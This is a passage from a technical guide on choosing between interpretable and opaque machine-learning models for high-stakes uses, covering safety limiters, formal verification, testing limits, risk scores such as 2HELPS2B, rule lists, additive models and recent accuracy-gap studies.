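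The usual way to protect people is to put something simpler in charge of the opaque model. Suppose a neural network steers a warehouse robot at 2 metres a second. A separate laser scanner, with a short program that engineers have checked, cuts the motor when anything comes too close. If the system takes 0.2 seconds to react, the robot travels 0.4 metres before it starts to brake. Slowing by 2 metres a second every second, it then needs one more second and one more metre to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers about 1.9 metres in that time. The scanner therefore has to act at 3.3 metres, plus an allowance for measurement error:

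0.4 + 1 + 1.9 = 3.3 metres

An inspector can check this rule with a tape measure and a stopwatch, without knowing anything about the network. The network moves to usage level C, and the safety integrity level applies to the scanner.

The drawback is that the robot will stop for harmless things, and in a narrow aisle it might hardly move. TR 5469 warns that if the limits are too tight, the model behaves like the limiter and there is little point in having the model. Restricting the operating conditions can help. At 1 metre a second the same calculation gives about 1.6 metres, so the operator could impose a lower speed in narrow aisles. Other common restrictions keep a vehicle to daylight, dry weather or roads that its developers have mapped. Such restrictions also make testing more meaningful, since there are fewer situations to cover.

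A monitor of this kind works best when it doesn't have to recognise what the network recognises. The scanner only needs to detect that something is there. On a motorway, a car that braked hard for every plastic bag would cause collisions, so its monitor would have to tell a bag from a child, which is the problem the network was meant to solve. Developers can also monitor the inputs and hand over to a back-up when a picture looks unlike the training data. But a network can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar picture, and recognising unfamiliar pictures is difficult.

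The monitor also has to be switched on. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was wheeling her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin describes how the sensors detected her but the system kept changing how it classified her during the last five seconds. Uber had disabled the automatic braking that Volvo had fitted to the car, in favour of a system that did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision.

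A human supervisor is a weaker safeguard than people tend to assume. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who cannot see black ice, does not understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over. An explanation might help here, but only if it were as short as "ice ahead".

### A proof about networks that nobody can read

Sometimes mathematicians can prove that a network will behave in a certain way even though nobody understands how it works. This is called formal verification, and the standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had a table of more than two gigabytes that scored each manoeuvre in each situation. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five options: carry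 on, turn weakly left, turn weakly right, turn strongly left or turn strongly right.

Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University checked these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). One rule was that the network must never advise carrying on when another aircraft is straight ahead, approaching, and between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. They proved the rule for all the distances, angles and speeds it covers, whereas testing could have checked only some of them.

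The method relies on how simple each unit is. A network has 300 units, and each one either passes on its input (on) or outputs zero (off). Once it is known which units are on, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to solve. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on–off patterns, about 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to try. The program instead expresses a violation of the rule as a set of equations and inequalities and searches for numbers that satisfy them all, fixing units as on or off only when it has to. If it rules out every solution, no input in the region breaks the rule. It did this for all 42 networks to which the rule applied. For a different rule, about when to continue a weak left turn, it found an input that broke the rule, which is equally useful to an engineer.

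For physical safety this is a serious challenge to the idea that people must be able to read a model. A proof covers cases that no reader would think of. But it covers only the rule that somebody wrote down, and several things could still go wrong:

- The rule concerns one moment. A series of sensible instructions could still lead to a collision, so engineers also have to analyse the whole encounter.
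- The five numbers could be wrong. If a sensor puts the other aircraft on the wrong side, the network may give the right advice for a situation that does not exist.
- The aircraft might turn more slowly than expected.
- Computers round numbers, and rounding can break a guarantee that assumes exact arithmetic.

The biggest obstacle for cameras is writing the rule. "Straight ahead and approaching" is easy to express as limits on distance, angle and speed, but nobody can express "contains a pedestrian" as limits on three million pixel values. For image networks, researchers usually prove something weaker, such as that slightly changing the pixels will not change the answer. A network that missed a pedestrian both before and after the change would still pass. TR 5469 also still describes extending such guarantees to large networks as a challenge.

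### How much testing can show

When failures are very rare, it becomes impractical for developers who have neither a readable model nor a proof to show reliability through a long record without accidents. London's argument from medicine, that evidence of reliability can take the place of understanding, depends on being able to collect that evidence.

Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of failure, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

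(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 trials can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Large passenger aircraft have to keep catastrophic failures below about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years for a single aircraft. If one failure occurred, the total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. Even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, which allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, would take 300,000 failure-free hours to show, or about 34 years for one machine running day and night.

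The same calculation applies to cars. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to do this. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the developer retrains the model, and the result applies only to conditions like those in the test. Simulation can add many more hours, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulator is.

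A monitor greatly reduces the testing the network needs. Suppose the target is still one dangerous failure in a billion hours, and a checked monitor catches all but one in 1,000 of the network's dangerous mistakes. The network may then make such a mistake once in a million hours, and showing this takes three million hours of testing. A thousand vehicles running continuously could do it in about four months. This works only if the network and the monitor fail independently. If fog blinds both the camera and the laser scanner, the monitor will tend to fail when the network does, and the developer cannot simply multiply the two rates.

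## Building the best interpretable candidate

A developer can make an opaque model look necessary by comparing it with a poor interpretable one. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) questions whether it is fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 neural network and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. Developers may make such comparisons by accident, because common software offers little help with interpretable models and many researchers have trained only in opaque ones. The developer should therefore set aside expertise and computing time for the interpretable model from the start.

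### Preparing the data

Improving the data can help a model more than changing the algorithm. Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid from records that included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts from the 1890s. When the data was held fixed, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the models, correcting the data and retraining, and the most accurate models they found used a few meaningful features. This is one researcher's account of their own project, but it fits the pneumonia study, where researchers found oddities in the records by reading the model's curves.

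The developer also has to check what the recorded outcome means. Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, adjusted a score that nurses at three Johns Hopkins hospitals use to judge which patients might fall. Only 498 of about 54,000 stays included a fall, and nurses had already taken precautions for the patients they worried about, so the records could not show who would have fallen without them. The researchers instead labelled patients high-risk mainly if staff had given them many precautions, such as bed alarms or constant observation. This workaround is reasonable, but a score trained on these labels partly predicts whom nurses worry about. Of the 498 stays with a fall, 108 were in the low-risk group, which nobody could learn from the score's points, however readable they are.

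Each feature should stand for something a person can name and check. The ICO wants developers who use unconventional data, such as readings from a phone's sensors, to record what attribute the data represent and how it could count as evidence. A bank that uses phone location in a credit model would have to write down what the location indicates about the applicant, and should leave the location out if it can't.

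### Points scores

A points score adds up a few whole numbers and converts the total into a risk:

score = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b*₀ + score)))

Each *x* is usually 1 if a finding is present and 0 if it is not. Each *b* is the number of points for that finding, and *b*₀ sets the risk of someone with no points. A person can see how many points each finding adds and redo the sum by hand.

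Developers have often made such scores by training a logistic regression and rounding its weights. Suppose five findings each have a weight of 0.4. A patient with all five gets a total of 2, which multiplies the odds of the outcome by e², or about 7. After rounding, all five weights are zero and the patient gets the same score as someone with no findings. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) reports a test in which rounding removed every feature, so the model gave everyone the same risk. Some developers multiply the weights before rounding so that small ones don't become zero, but this exaggerates the risks. For example, multiplying a weight of 1 by 5 changes its effect on the odds from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 148.

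Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, searches among whole-number scores directly for the one that minimises

average logistic loss + *C* × number of features used

The logistic loss is large when the model gives a low probability to what happened. *C* is the amount of fit the developer will give up to remove one feature. The software splits the possible scores into regions and discards any that cannot contain a score better than the best found so far. Once it has checked or discarded every region, it has proved that no other score within the developer's limits does better on the training data. If the score is still poor, the developer then knows that the limits are too strict or the features too weak. The proof can take a long time. With five features allowed, the software completed it within 20 minutes on only two of six datasets, although it found good scores on the others.

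Several later methods change the search or its aim:

- *FasterRisk* (2022) produces a collection of scores, so that experts can pick the one whose items they find easiest to check. It also tries different multipliers for the weights, which helps with the rounding problem.
- Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, choose the points that lead to the best decisions. Net benefit counts the people a score rightly flags and subtracts a penalty for those it wrongly flags.
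- Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, build the table from yes–no splits. Their software repeatedly adds the split that best reduces the remaining error, then merges repeated splits into one line.

Georgantas and Richiardi's score for heart failure gives 1.1 points for smoking, 0.4 for being male and 1.9 for a heart that pumps out less than half its blood with each beat. A developer could multiply all the points by ten to make a table of whole numbers that people can add up by hand.

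Points scores work poorly when the effect of one finding depends on another. If a drug is dangerous only for people with kidney disease, the score has to add points for everyone who takes it, unless the developer includes a separate item for the combination.

### The 2HELPS2B seizure score

Patients in intensive care can have seizures that nobody sees, so doctors monitor their brain activity by electroencephalography (EEG). In *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) used RiskSLIM and 5,427 EEG recordings to build a seizure risk score. The score's name, 2HELPS2B, lists its items, according to the University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's *New clinical tool identifies patients likely to have seizures*.

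| Part of the name | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A repeating pattern faster than 2 hertz (twice a second) | 1 |
| E | Isolated epileptic spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| L | Certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or on both sides independently | 1 |
| P | "Plus" features: extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| S | An earlier seizure | 1 |
| 2B | Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

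The team merged three patterns into item L because they carried a similar risk and rarely occurred together. For item 2H, the team tried cut-offs every half hertz from 0.5 to 3 and kept the one that predicted best.

The points become a risk through

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(3 − score))

With no points, exp(3) is about 20.1, so *p* = 1/21.1, or about 5%. The formula reproduces the published risks, but those also need checking against patients' outcomes. Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020) did this with 2,111 new patients in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*.

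| Score | Risk from the formula | Published risk | Seizures in the original data | Seizures in the new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73.1% | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 | 88.1% | 88% | 84% | 93% (5 or more) |
| 6 | 95.3% | Over 95% | 92% | |

The match is good for such a small model, but the model underestimates the risk at 2 points in both groups. Whole-number points make this hard to fix, because each point multiplies the odds by 2.7 and changing the 3 in the formula would change the risk at every score. The error may matter little in practice, because the 2020 study recommends at least 24 hours of monitoring for anyone with 2 points or more. It recommends 12 hours for 1 point and finds one hour enough for a patient with none.

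A patient who has had a seizure before and whose EEG shows one-sided discharges at 2.5 hertz scores 3 points, or a 50% risk. If the record of the earlier seizure turns out to belong to someone else, the doctor can subtract a point and see that the risk falls to 27%.

Only the last step is this easy to follow. A trained specialist first has to decide whether the EEG shows brief rhythmic discharges, and a wrong answer changes the score by 2 points. The published risks may also not apply in other settings. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 670 EEGs, over three-quarters of them from patients with suspected seizures or unexplained altered consciousness. A hospital that uses the score on different patients should compare the predicted and observed risks again.

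### Constraints a developer can impose

RiskSLIM and similar methods let the developer write requirements into the search.

| Constraint | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Few features (sparsity) | At most four inputs | People can check the whole model |
| Small whole numbers | Points from −5 to 5 | People can add them without a calculator |
| Risk that only rises (monotonicity) | An earlier seizure can never lower the risk | The model cannot contradict what experts are sure of |
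| Ordered categories | Patients in their 70s get at least as many points for age as those in their 60s | Neighbouring categories make sense together |
| Few cut-offs | At most three age limits | People have less to look up |
| No duplicates | "Male" or "female", but not both | Two features do not share one effect |
| Limit on group differences | A limit on the ratio of two groups' selection rates | One group is not selected far more often |

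*Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) gives the same practical reason for using small whole numbers: people find them easier to add. For a points score, monotonicity means that *b* cannot be negative.

Every constraint can reduce accuracy, and an exact search measures by how much. The doctors behind 2HELPS2B later asked for a version with at most four inputs and several other restrictions. Ustun and Rudin found the best score that met them all, and its AUC was 0.801, versus 0.819 for the original. The doctors could then decide whether a quicker score was worth the lower AUC.

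A monotonicity constraint can hide a problem in the data. If the pneumonia researchers had required that asthma never lower the predicted risk, its weight would probably have been zero. The model would have given asthmatic patients the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients, and nobody would have seen the odd result that led the team to the cause. It is better to train the model without the constraint first, investigate anything surprising, and then add the constraint. The constraint is also wrong where risk falls and then rises, as it may with body weight.

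### Rule lists and decision trees

A rule list tests its conditions in order and stops at the first one that applies. Older methods build rule lists and decision trees greedily, choosing the condition that helps most at each step without reconsidering earlier choices.

Greedy methods can miss conditions that are useful only together. Suppose benefit fraud is common when a claimant's form and the tax records disagree about whether she has a job, and rare when they agree. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the form nor the tax records alone would help predict fraud. A greedy method may ignore both, even though together they would identify most of the fraud. Rudin warns that greedy methods might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate.

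An optimised method considers the list or tree as a whole and minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. With 10,000 training cases, that means correcting at least 100 mistakes.

There are far too many possible lists to test one by one, so the software must rule out many at once. CORELS, the algorithm behind the short list that predicts arrest, does this with mathematical shortcuts. Suppose the best list so far has a total of 0.30, and another list begins with two rules that misclassify 29% of all cases. Later rules apply only to the remaining cases and cannot correct those mistakes, so any list that begins this way has a total of at least 0.29 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.31. The software can discard all such lists. On the arrest data, CORELS found the best list in under a minute.

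The formula counts every mistake equally, which is a problem when the outcome is rare. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, a model that flags no claims has an error of 0.01 and no rules, so it scores 0.01. With λ set to 0.01, a single rule that caught all the fraud and nothing else would get the same score. The developer needs to give missed fraud more weight or choose a much smaller λ.

Rules give a complete reason for each decision that a person can read, and they can express how conditions combine, which a plain points score cannot. But their predictions jump abruptly. The arrest list would change its prediction for a man with no prior offences when he turned 21. Each rule in a list also applies only to people the earlier rules did not catch, so nobody can judge the tenth without remembering the first nine. In a large tree, the path to any one answer may still be short, but checking the whole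 tree becomes impractical. Similar cautions apply when a language model drafts the rules.

### Additive models and boosting machines

A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

*g*(expected outcome) = *b*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

For a yes–no outcome, *g* is usually the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose *b*₀ is −2, which is a risk of 12%. If a patient's age adds 0.5 and their heart rate adds 0.8, the total is −0.7, a risk of 33%. A doctor can look up both numbers on the curves and see what another heart rate would have added. But the doctor must remember that the curves are in log-odds, so adding 0.8 raises a 12% risk to 23% and a 50% risk to 69%.

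The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern way to train these curves. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe how it works:

1. The software takes one feature and trains a very small decision tree on the errors that remain.
2. It adds a little of that tree to the feature's curve, moves to the next feature, and goes round them all many times.
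3. It finds pairs of features that matter together and adds a term *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) for each, which people can view as a coloured grid.
4. It repeats the process on different samples of the data and averages the curves.

The finished model is a set of lookup tables, even though training it may involve thousands of trees. It can still become hard to read. A model with 20 features and 30 of their 190 possible pairs would need 50 charts. The curves can also contain bumps caused by chance, especially where there are few cases.

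Liyanage and Thayasivam tried three refinements, and none changed the AUC by more than about 0.006. Automatic tuning cut training time on an income dataset from 240 seconds to 26, which makes it easier to retrain a model after correcting the data. Tuning that penalised differences between men and women moved sex from the fourth most important feature to the tenth. That alone does not show that the results became more equal, because occupation and other features can carry much of the same information as sex.

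The third refinement needs more caution. The researchers trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and reconstructs them, and used it to give each case a starting score for the EBM to improve on. If the finished model still needs this starting score for new cases, its curves explain only the EBM's correction to that score.

### Models for images

None of these families can use an image's pixels directly. A developer can instead have a neural network process the image and make the later steps readable.

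A prototype model compares parts of a new picture with stored examples. Suppose it has three examples of fractures. The network turns each patch of an X-ray into a list of numbers, and the model measures the distance *d* between that list and the list for each example. One common measure of similarity is

*s* = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε))

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The model keeps the best match for each example and adds them up:

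score for "fracture" = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃

A radiologist using a prototype model can compare the matching patches side by side. Rudin describes a network that relied on the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicated the equipment used. If a prototype model did the same, the radiologist might see it matching the lettering. But the model's network still determines which patches count as similar. A radiologist may think two patches match because of their shape when the model matched them because of their brightness.

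The ICO's *Annexe 2* suggests combining prototypes with "criticisms", which are parts of the data that the model represents badly. The criticisms give people some warning of where the model may fail.

A concept model works in two steps:

concepts = *g*(image), result = *f*(concepts)

The network *g* estimates concepts that experts have names for, such as a bone spur or a narrowed joint. A small readable model *f* then combines these estimates. If the network wrongly detects a bone spur, a doctor can correct the estimate and see the new result. The developer needs training images that experts have labelled for each concept, which is expensive. The estimates can also carry hidden information. For example, the difference between 0.61 and 0.64 for "bone spur" may reflect something else in the picture. Rounding the estimates to yes or no reduces this problem but may make the model less accurate.

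In both designs only the final steps are interpretable, and the developer should say so when describing the model.

### Using a challenger model to find features

An opaque model can help improve an interpretable one without making any decisions. The ICO found that some banks and insurers train an opaque challenger model on the same data as their interpretable model. They use the challenger for comparison and to choose or design features.

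In the loan example, the boosted trees showed that a short time in a job and heavy card use together added more risk than the two did separately. The bank could add a line for this to its points score, such as "under a year in the job and over 80% of card limits in use: minus 6 points", which an applicant could understand and dispute. The challenger might also lead the bank to consider multiplying months at an address by the square root of card use. If nobody can say what the result measures, the bank should not use it, even if it improves the predictions.

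The ICO sets conditions for this practice:

- The developer must use the challenger lawfully, responsibly and openly, and document how it shaped the features.
- The developer must justify any highly engineered feature and record what it represents and how it could count as evidence.
- If the challenger processes the data of people who are subject to the decisions, the developer must record this, even if the purpose is only comparison.
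- If the challenger's results enter into actual decisions, it must meet the same standards of explanation as the main model.

The last condition is easy to break by accident. If a loan officer sees the challenger's risk estimate beside the points score, the estimate becomes part of the decision.

### Additive accounts of complex tabular models

Some recent methods explain each prediction as a sum of contributions but rely on a much more complex model. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that can make predictions about a new table of data from labelled examples, without further training. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes a method that uses one to build a separate linear rule for each case. The method first fits one linear rule to the network's predictions for the whole dataset. For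 each new case, it finds the training cases that the network represents most similarly, fits a second linear rule to the first rule's errors on those cases, and adds the two rules together.

The contribution of each feature is

weight × (the person's value − the average value)

These contributions and a baseline add up exactly to the score. Because they are part of the model's actual calculation, they are more trustworthy than a surrogate model's explanation. But Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions do not show how features influence the choice of similar cases or the fitted weights, so those parts remain opaque.

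Because the weights and the baseline can differ for every applicant, the same debt may lower two people's scores by different amounts, and a bank can't publish one rule in advance. If an applicant's answer changes, the network may use different similar cases and produce a different rule. To work out what would have changed the decision, the bank therefore has to run the whole system again and can't rely on the weights. A second version of the method trains a set of regional rules beforehand and blends them for each person. Inspectors could read those rules, but the blend still depends on the network.

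ShapPFN, another recent method, uses a foundation model to produce one contribution per feature, then adds them up. The network calculates each contribution internally, so an applicant could learn how much her debt counted against her but not how the network arrived at that amount. For high-stakes decisions, it seems safest to treat both methods as opaque candidates with unusually good explanations.

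### Signs that a model is interpretable in name only

A developer can meet every formal requirement of an interpretable model family and still produce a model that nobody understands.

A model with too many terms is hard to follow. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two. A developer can test this by giving the intended readers the model and ten cases, and seeing whether they can work out the results and say what mattered.

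A points table with five lines may still be mostly opaque if one line, worth up to 40 points, is a supplier's risk score that the table's users can't interpret.

When two inputs are correlated, a model can divide their shared effect between them in many ways. Suppose income (*a*) and rent (*b*), measured on suitable scales, are always equal in the training data. Then 2*a*, *a* + *b* and 5*a* − 3*b* all give the same predictions there. Rent has no effect in the first, counts as much as income in the second, and counts in the opposite direction in the third. The bank's letter to an applicant would depend on which version the software produced, and the three would disagree about someone who moved somewhere cheaper. The developer can detect this problem by retraining the model on several samples and checking whether the weights change much. Replacing the two inputs with a single feature, such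 as rent as a share of income, often solves it.

A model's coefficients can be misread as causal effects. In Georgantas and Richiardi's heart failure score, smoking roughly triples the risk. They expect the effect to shrink if the model included exercise and social factors, so the score does not show how much a patient would gain by quitting. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* likewise warns that explanations of a predictive model describe associations. A bank can truthfully tell an applicant that three more years in her job would have raised her score, but it can't conclude from the model that staying in the job would make her more likely to repay.

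## Measuring how much accuracy the interpretable model gives up

After building the best interpretable model they can, a developer needs to know how much less accurate it is than the best opaque one, a difference called the accuracy gap. Complex models often do no better than much simpler ones on well-prepared, structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, incomes and missed payments, though many people expect a large gap. Rudin, writing mainly about structured data of this kind, calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable.

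The words "necessarily" and "often" leave room for an accuracy gap on any particular task, and Rudin's examples vary in strength. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team entered an additive model instead and won a prize, and interpretable models performed as well as opaque ones on the data. Rudin also points out that the short CORELS rule list predicts arrests in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. This is weaker evidence because experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than training it to be as accurate as possible. The comparison is a good argument against paying for COMPAS, but a well-trained opaque model might still be more accurate than both.

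### Why an accurate simple model often exists

Rudin's explanation starts from the fact that many different models can predict the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model *f* in a chosen collection for which

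error(*f*) ≤ lowest error + θ

The errors are measured on the training data, and θ is a small tolerance that the developer chooses. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives 1–3% as a typical drop in accuracy. If the best model misclassifies 20% of benefit claims and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 21%.

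Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, sets out why noisy data should favour simple models:

1. Two claimants with identical records may behave differently, and no model can predict the difference from those records.
2. A complex model fits some of these accidents in its training data and then does worse on new cases, so the developer moves to a simpler family.
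3. A larger share of the models in the simpler family are about equally good.
4. With so many good models, some are likely to be close to an even simpler one.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) supports the third step with results from 19 datasets, where the share of good models fell as decision trees and linear models became more complex.

Semenova and colleagues proved that a simple and accurate model exists under certain assumptions. Models can be pictured as points that lie close together when their predictions are similar. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one within distance δ, and that the Rashomon set contains some complex model and everything within δ of it. The set must then contain the simple model near that complex one, so the simple model's error is at most θ above the lowest.

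Either assumption can fail. A short list of rules about pixel brightness can't recognise pedestrians nearly as well as a good neural network. Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate in vision and language, where the right answer usually involves little chance. Whether a photograph contains a chair, for example, is not random. The argument is therefore much stronger for predicting who will repay a loan than for reading an X-ray.

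Even where the proof's assumptions hold, the developer still faces several problems. A "simpler" model may be too long for anyone to follow. Finding the best sparse model can also be NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. A loss of accuracy within the tolerance may matter to people, since one percentage point of 400,000 benefit claims is 4,000 more mistakes. Two models with the same average error can also make their mistakes about different people, so the simple one may be worse for a particular group.

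Semenova and colleagues suggest a quick check, in which the developer first runs several standard methods, such as boosted trees, a support vector machine and logistic regression. If they all perform similarly on new data, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a good interpretable model is more likely to succeed. If the boosted trees are clearly more accurate, the developer should suspect a real accuracy gap, or an important combination of features that the simpler models lack.

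The same researchers tried decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree on 52 public datasets. On all of them, the lowest error fell at first, then levelled off as the share of good models began to shrink. That point was often a good place to stop adding complexity. A developer can look for it by making a tree one level deeper at a time.

### What recent comparisons found

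Most studies report AUC, as the pneumonia study did. If we randomly paired 100 people who have the outcome with 100 who don't, a model with an AUC of 0.91 would assign the higher risk to the person with the outcome in about 91 of the pairs. AUC depends only on how the model ranks people by risk, so it doesn't show how many people a hospital would miss at the threshold it uses. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, depends on the threshold.

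Three papers from 2026 allow a comparison of accuracy between interpretable and opaque models. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues tested their adjusted fall-risk score against XGBoost, a program that trains boosted trees. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer used both kinds of model to study explanations. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues predicted which donated kidneys would be hard to place.

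| Study | Measure | Interpretable | Opaque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganjkhanloo and colleagues: fall risk | AUC | 0.91 (points score) | 0.94 (XGBoost) | 0.03 |
| Selbæk and Hammer: public datasets | AUC | 0.900 (additive model) | 0.917 (average of four families) | 0.017 |
| Pollack and colleagues: kidneys | Accuracy | 0.788 (decision tree) | 0.815 (XGBoost) | 0.027 |

The opaque model performs slightly better in all three comparisons. In the pneumonia study, by contrast, the best additive model slightly outperformed both opaque models.

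The fall-risk gap is hard to interpret because the labels came from the precautions nurses took, so XGBoost may only have been better at recognising whom nurses worried about. The researchers also left out nearly 13,000 patients whose care put them in neither the high-risk nor the low-risk group. Those patients were probably the hardest to rank, so both AUCs may be higher than a hospital would see in practice. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. The score trailed XGBoost by 0.07 (0.85 against 0.92) on the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged patients are high-risk. But the score's performance held up better than XGBoost's when the researchers changed the number of precautions that counted as high risk.

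Selbæk and Hammer's AUCs come from small public datasets, the largest with 5,404 rows, which they split at random into training and test cases. A plain linear model scored 0.883, so replacing its straight lines with curves closed half of its gap to the opaque models. They attribute the rest to interactions between features, some of which a developer could add to the interpretable model as pairs of features. But their figure for the opaque models is an average of random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. A developer would use whichever did best on the task, so the gap to that model would be larger.

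#### The kidney results

Nearly 30% of the kidneys that US teams recover from deceased donors are never transplanted, often because they deteriorate while one patient after another turns them down. Pollack and colleagues predicted whether a patient in the first 100 places on a kidney's list would accept it. They trained their models on 100,674 kidneys and tested them on 21,574 others. On the test kidneys, the decision tree had an accuracy of 0.788 and made about 580 more wrong predictions than XGBoost. A random forest had an accuracy of 0.801, and logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.758 using only five features.

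The comparison might be unfair to the tree, because the researchers built it with CART, a greedy method from 1984. An optimised tree might have come closer to XGBoost's accuracy. But the CART tree already had more than 60 end points, so a person would struggle to check all of it, and a tree small enough to read might have been less accurate.

Pollack and colleagues also combined the tree with 80 rules taken from the random forest, and used XGBoost for the cases these could not settle. The combined system's accuracy was 0.802. It almost matched XGBoost (0.849 against 0.853) where the tree and the rules were both confident and agreed, which covered 79% of kidneys. The gap was larger where only the tree was confident (0.565 against 0.658) or only the rules were (0.606 against 0.653). These two groups made up 14% of kidneys but accounted for about two-thirds of the extra cost of the system's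 mistakes. A developer who finds a gap should check whether it is concentrated in a few difficult cases, because better features or a human decision for those cases might remove most of it.

The gap also affects how many kidneys are flagged for faster placement. Of 2,738 better-quality kidneys in the test data that had gone unused, XGBoost flagged 2,079 and the combined system flagged 1,920, which is 159 fewer. Nobody knows how many of those 159 would have reached a patient, since a flag only changes how the kidney is offered.

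The test was also easier for both kinds of model than real use would be. The researchers divided donors at random, so every year appeared in both the training and the test data. The share of kidneys accepted early fell from 72% in 2016–2019 to 58% in 2023–2025. Because the test mixed those years, it can't show which model would perform better on next year's kidneys.

### Benchmarks that include pretrained models

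A developer can also underestimate the gap by comparing against an outdated opaque model. The strongest models for tables now include pretrained ones, called tabular foundation models. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) names two of these, TabPFN v2.5 and TabICLv2, as the best on the TabArena benchmark. It also reports that CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, does very well without tuning. The models change quickly, and *TabReliBench* (2026) already cites two newer ones from September, TabPFN-3.5 and TabFM.

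Benchmarks have also grown. *OmniTabBench* (2026) compares eight models at their default settings and includes TabPFN on a subset of 1,815 datasets. *TopBench* (2026) reports that recent benchmark studies found no single model family that is best on all real datasets. Tree ensembles, pretrained models and some other neural networks each do well on different data.

These results help a developer choose an opaque candidate, but they don't measure the accuracy gap because they compare only opaque model families. They do give a reason to retest Rudin's July 2025 claim that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems, since pretrained networks now lead at least one major ranking of models for tabular data. These networks may still be only slightly better than a good additive model on noisy data, but a comparison would have to include them to show that.

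### When the data change after training

Some researchers argue that simple models also hold up better under distribution shift. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, tested this on 68,546 intensive care stays. Lukas trained a neural network and a logistic regression on stays from 2008–2014 to predict deaths, then applied both models unchanged to later years.

| Period | Neural network (AUC) | Logistic regression (AUC) |
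|---|---|---|
| 2008–2014, the training data | 0.954 | 0.733 |
| 2015–2016 | 0.740 | 0.716 |
| 2017–2019 | 0.760 | 0.739 |

The network's AUC fell by 0.194 between the first and last periods, while the simple model's barely changed. Lukas therefore judges the simple model better. But the network still had the higher AUC in both later periods, by 0.024 and 0.021. On this evidence, a hospital that wanted the most accurate ranking of its patients in 2017 should have preferred the network.

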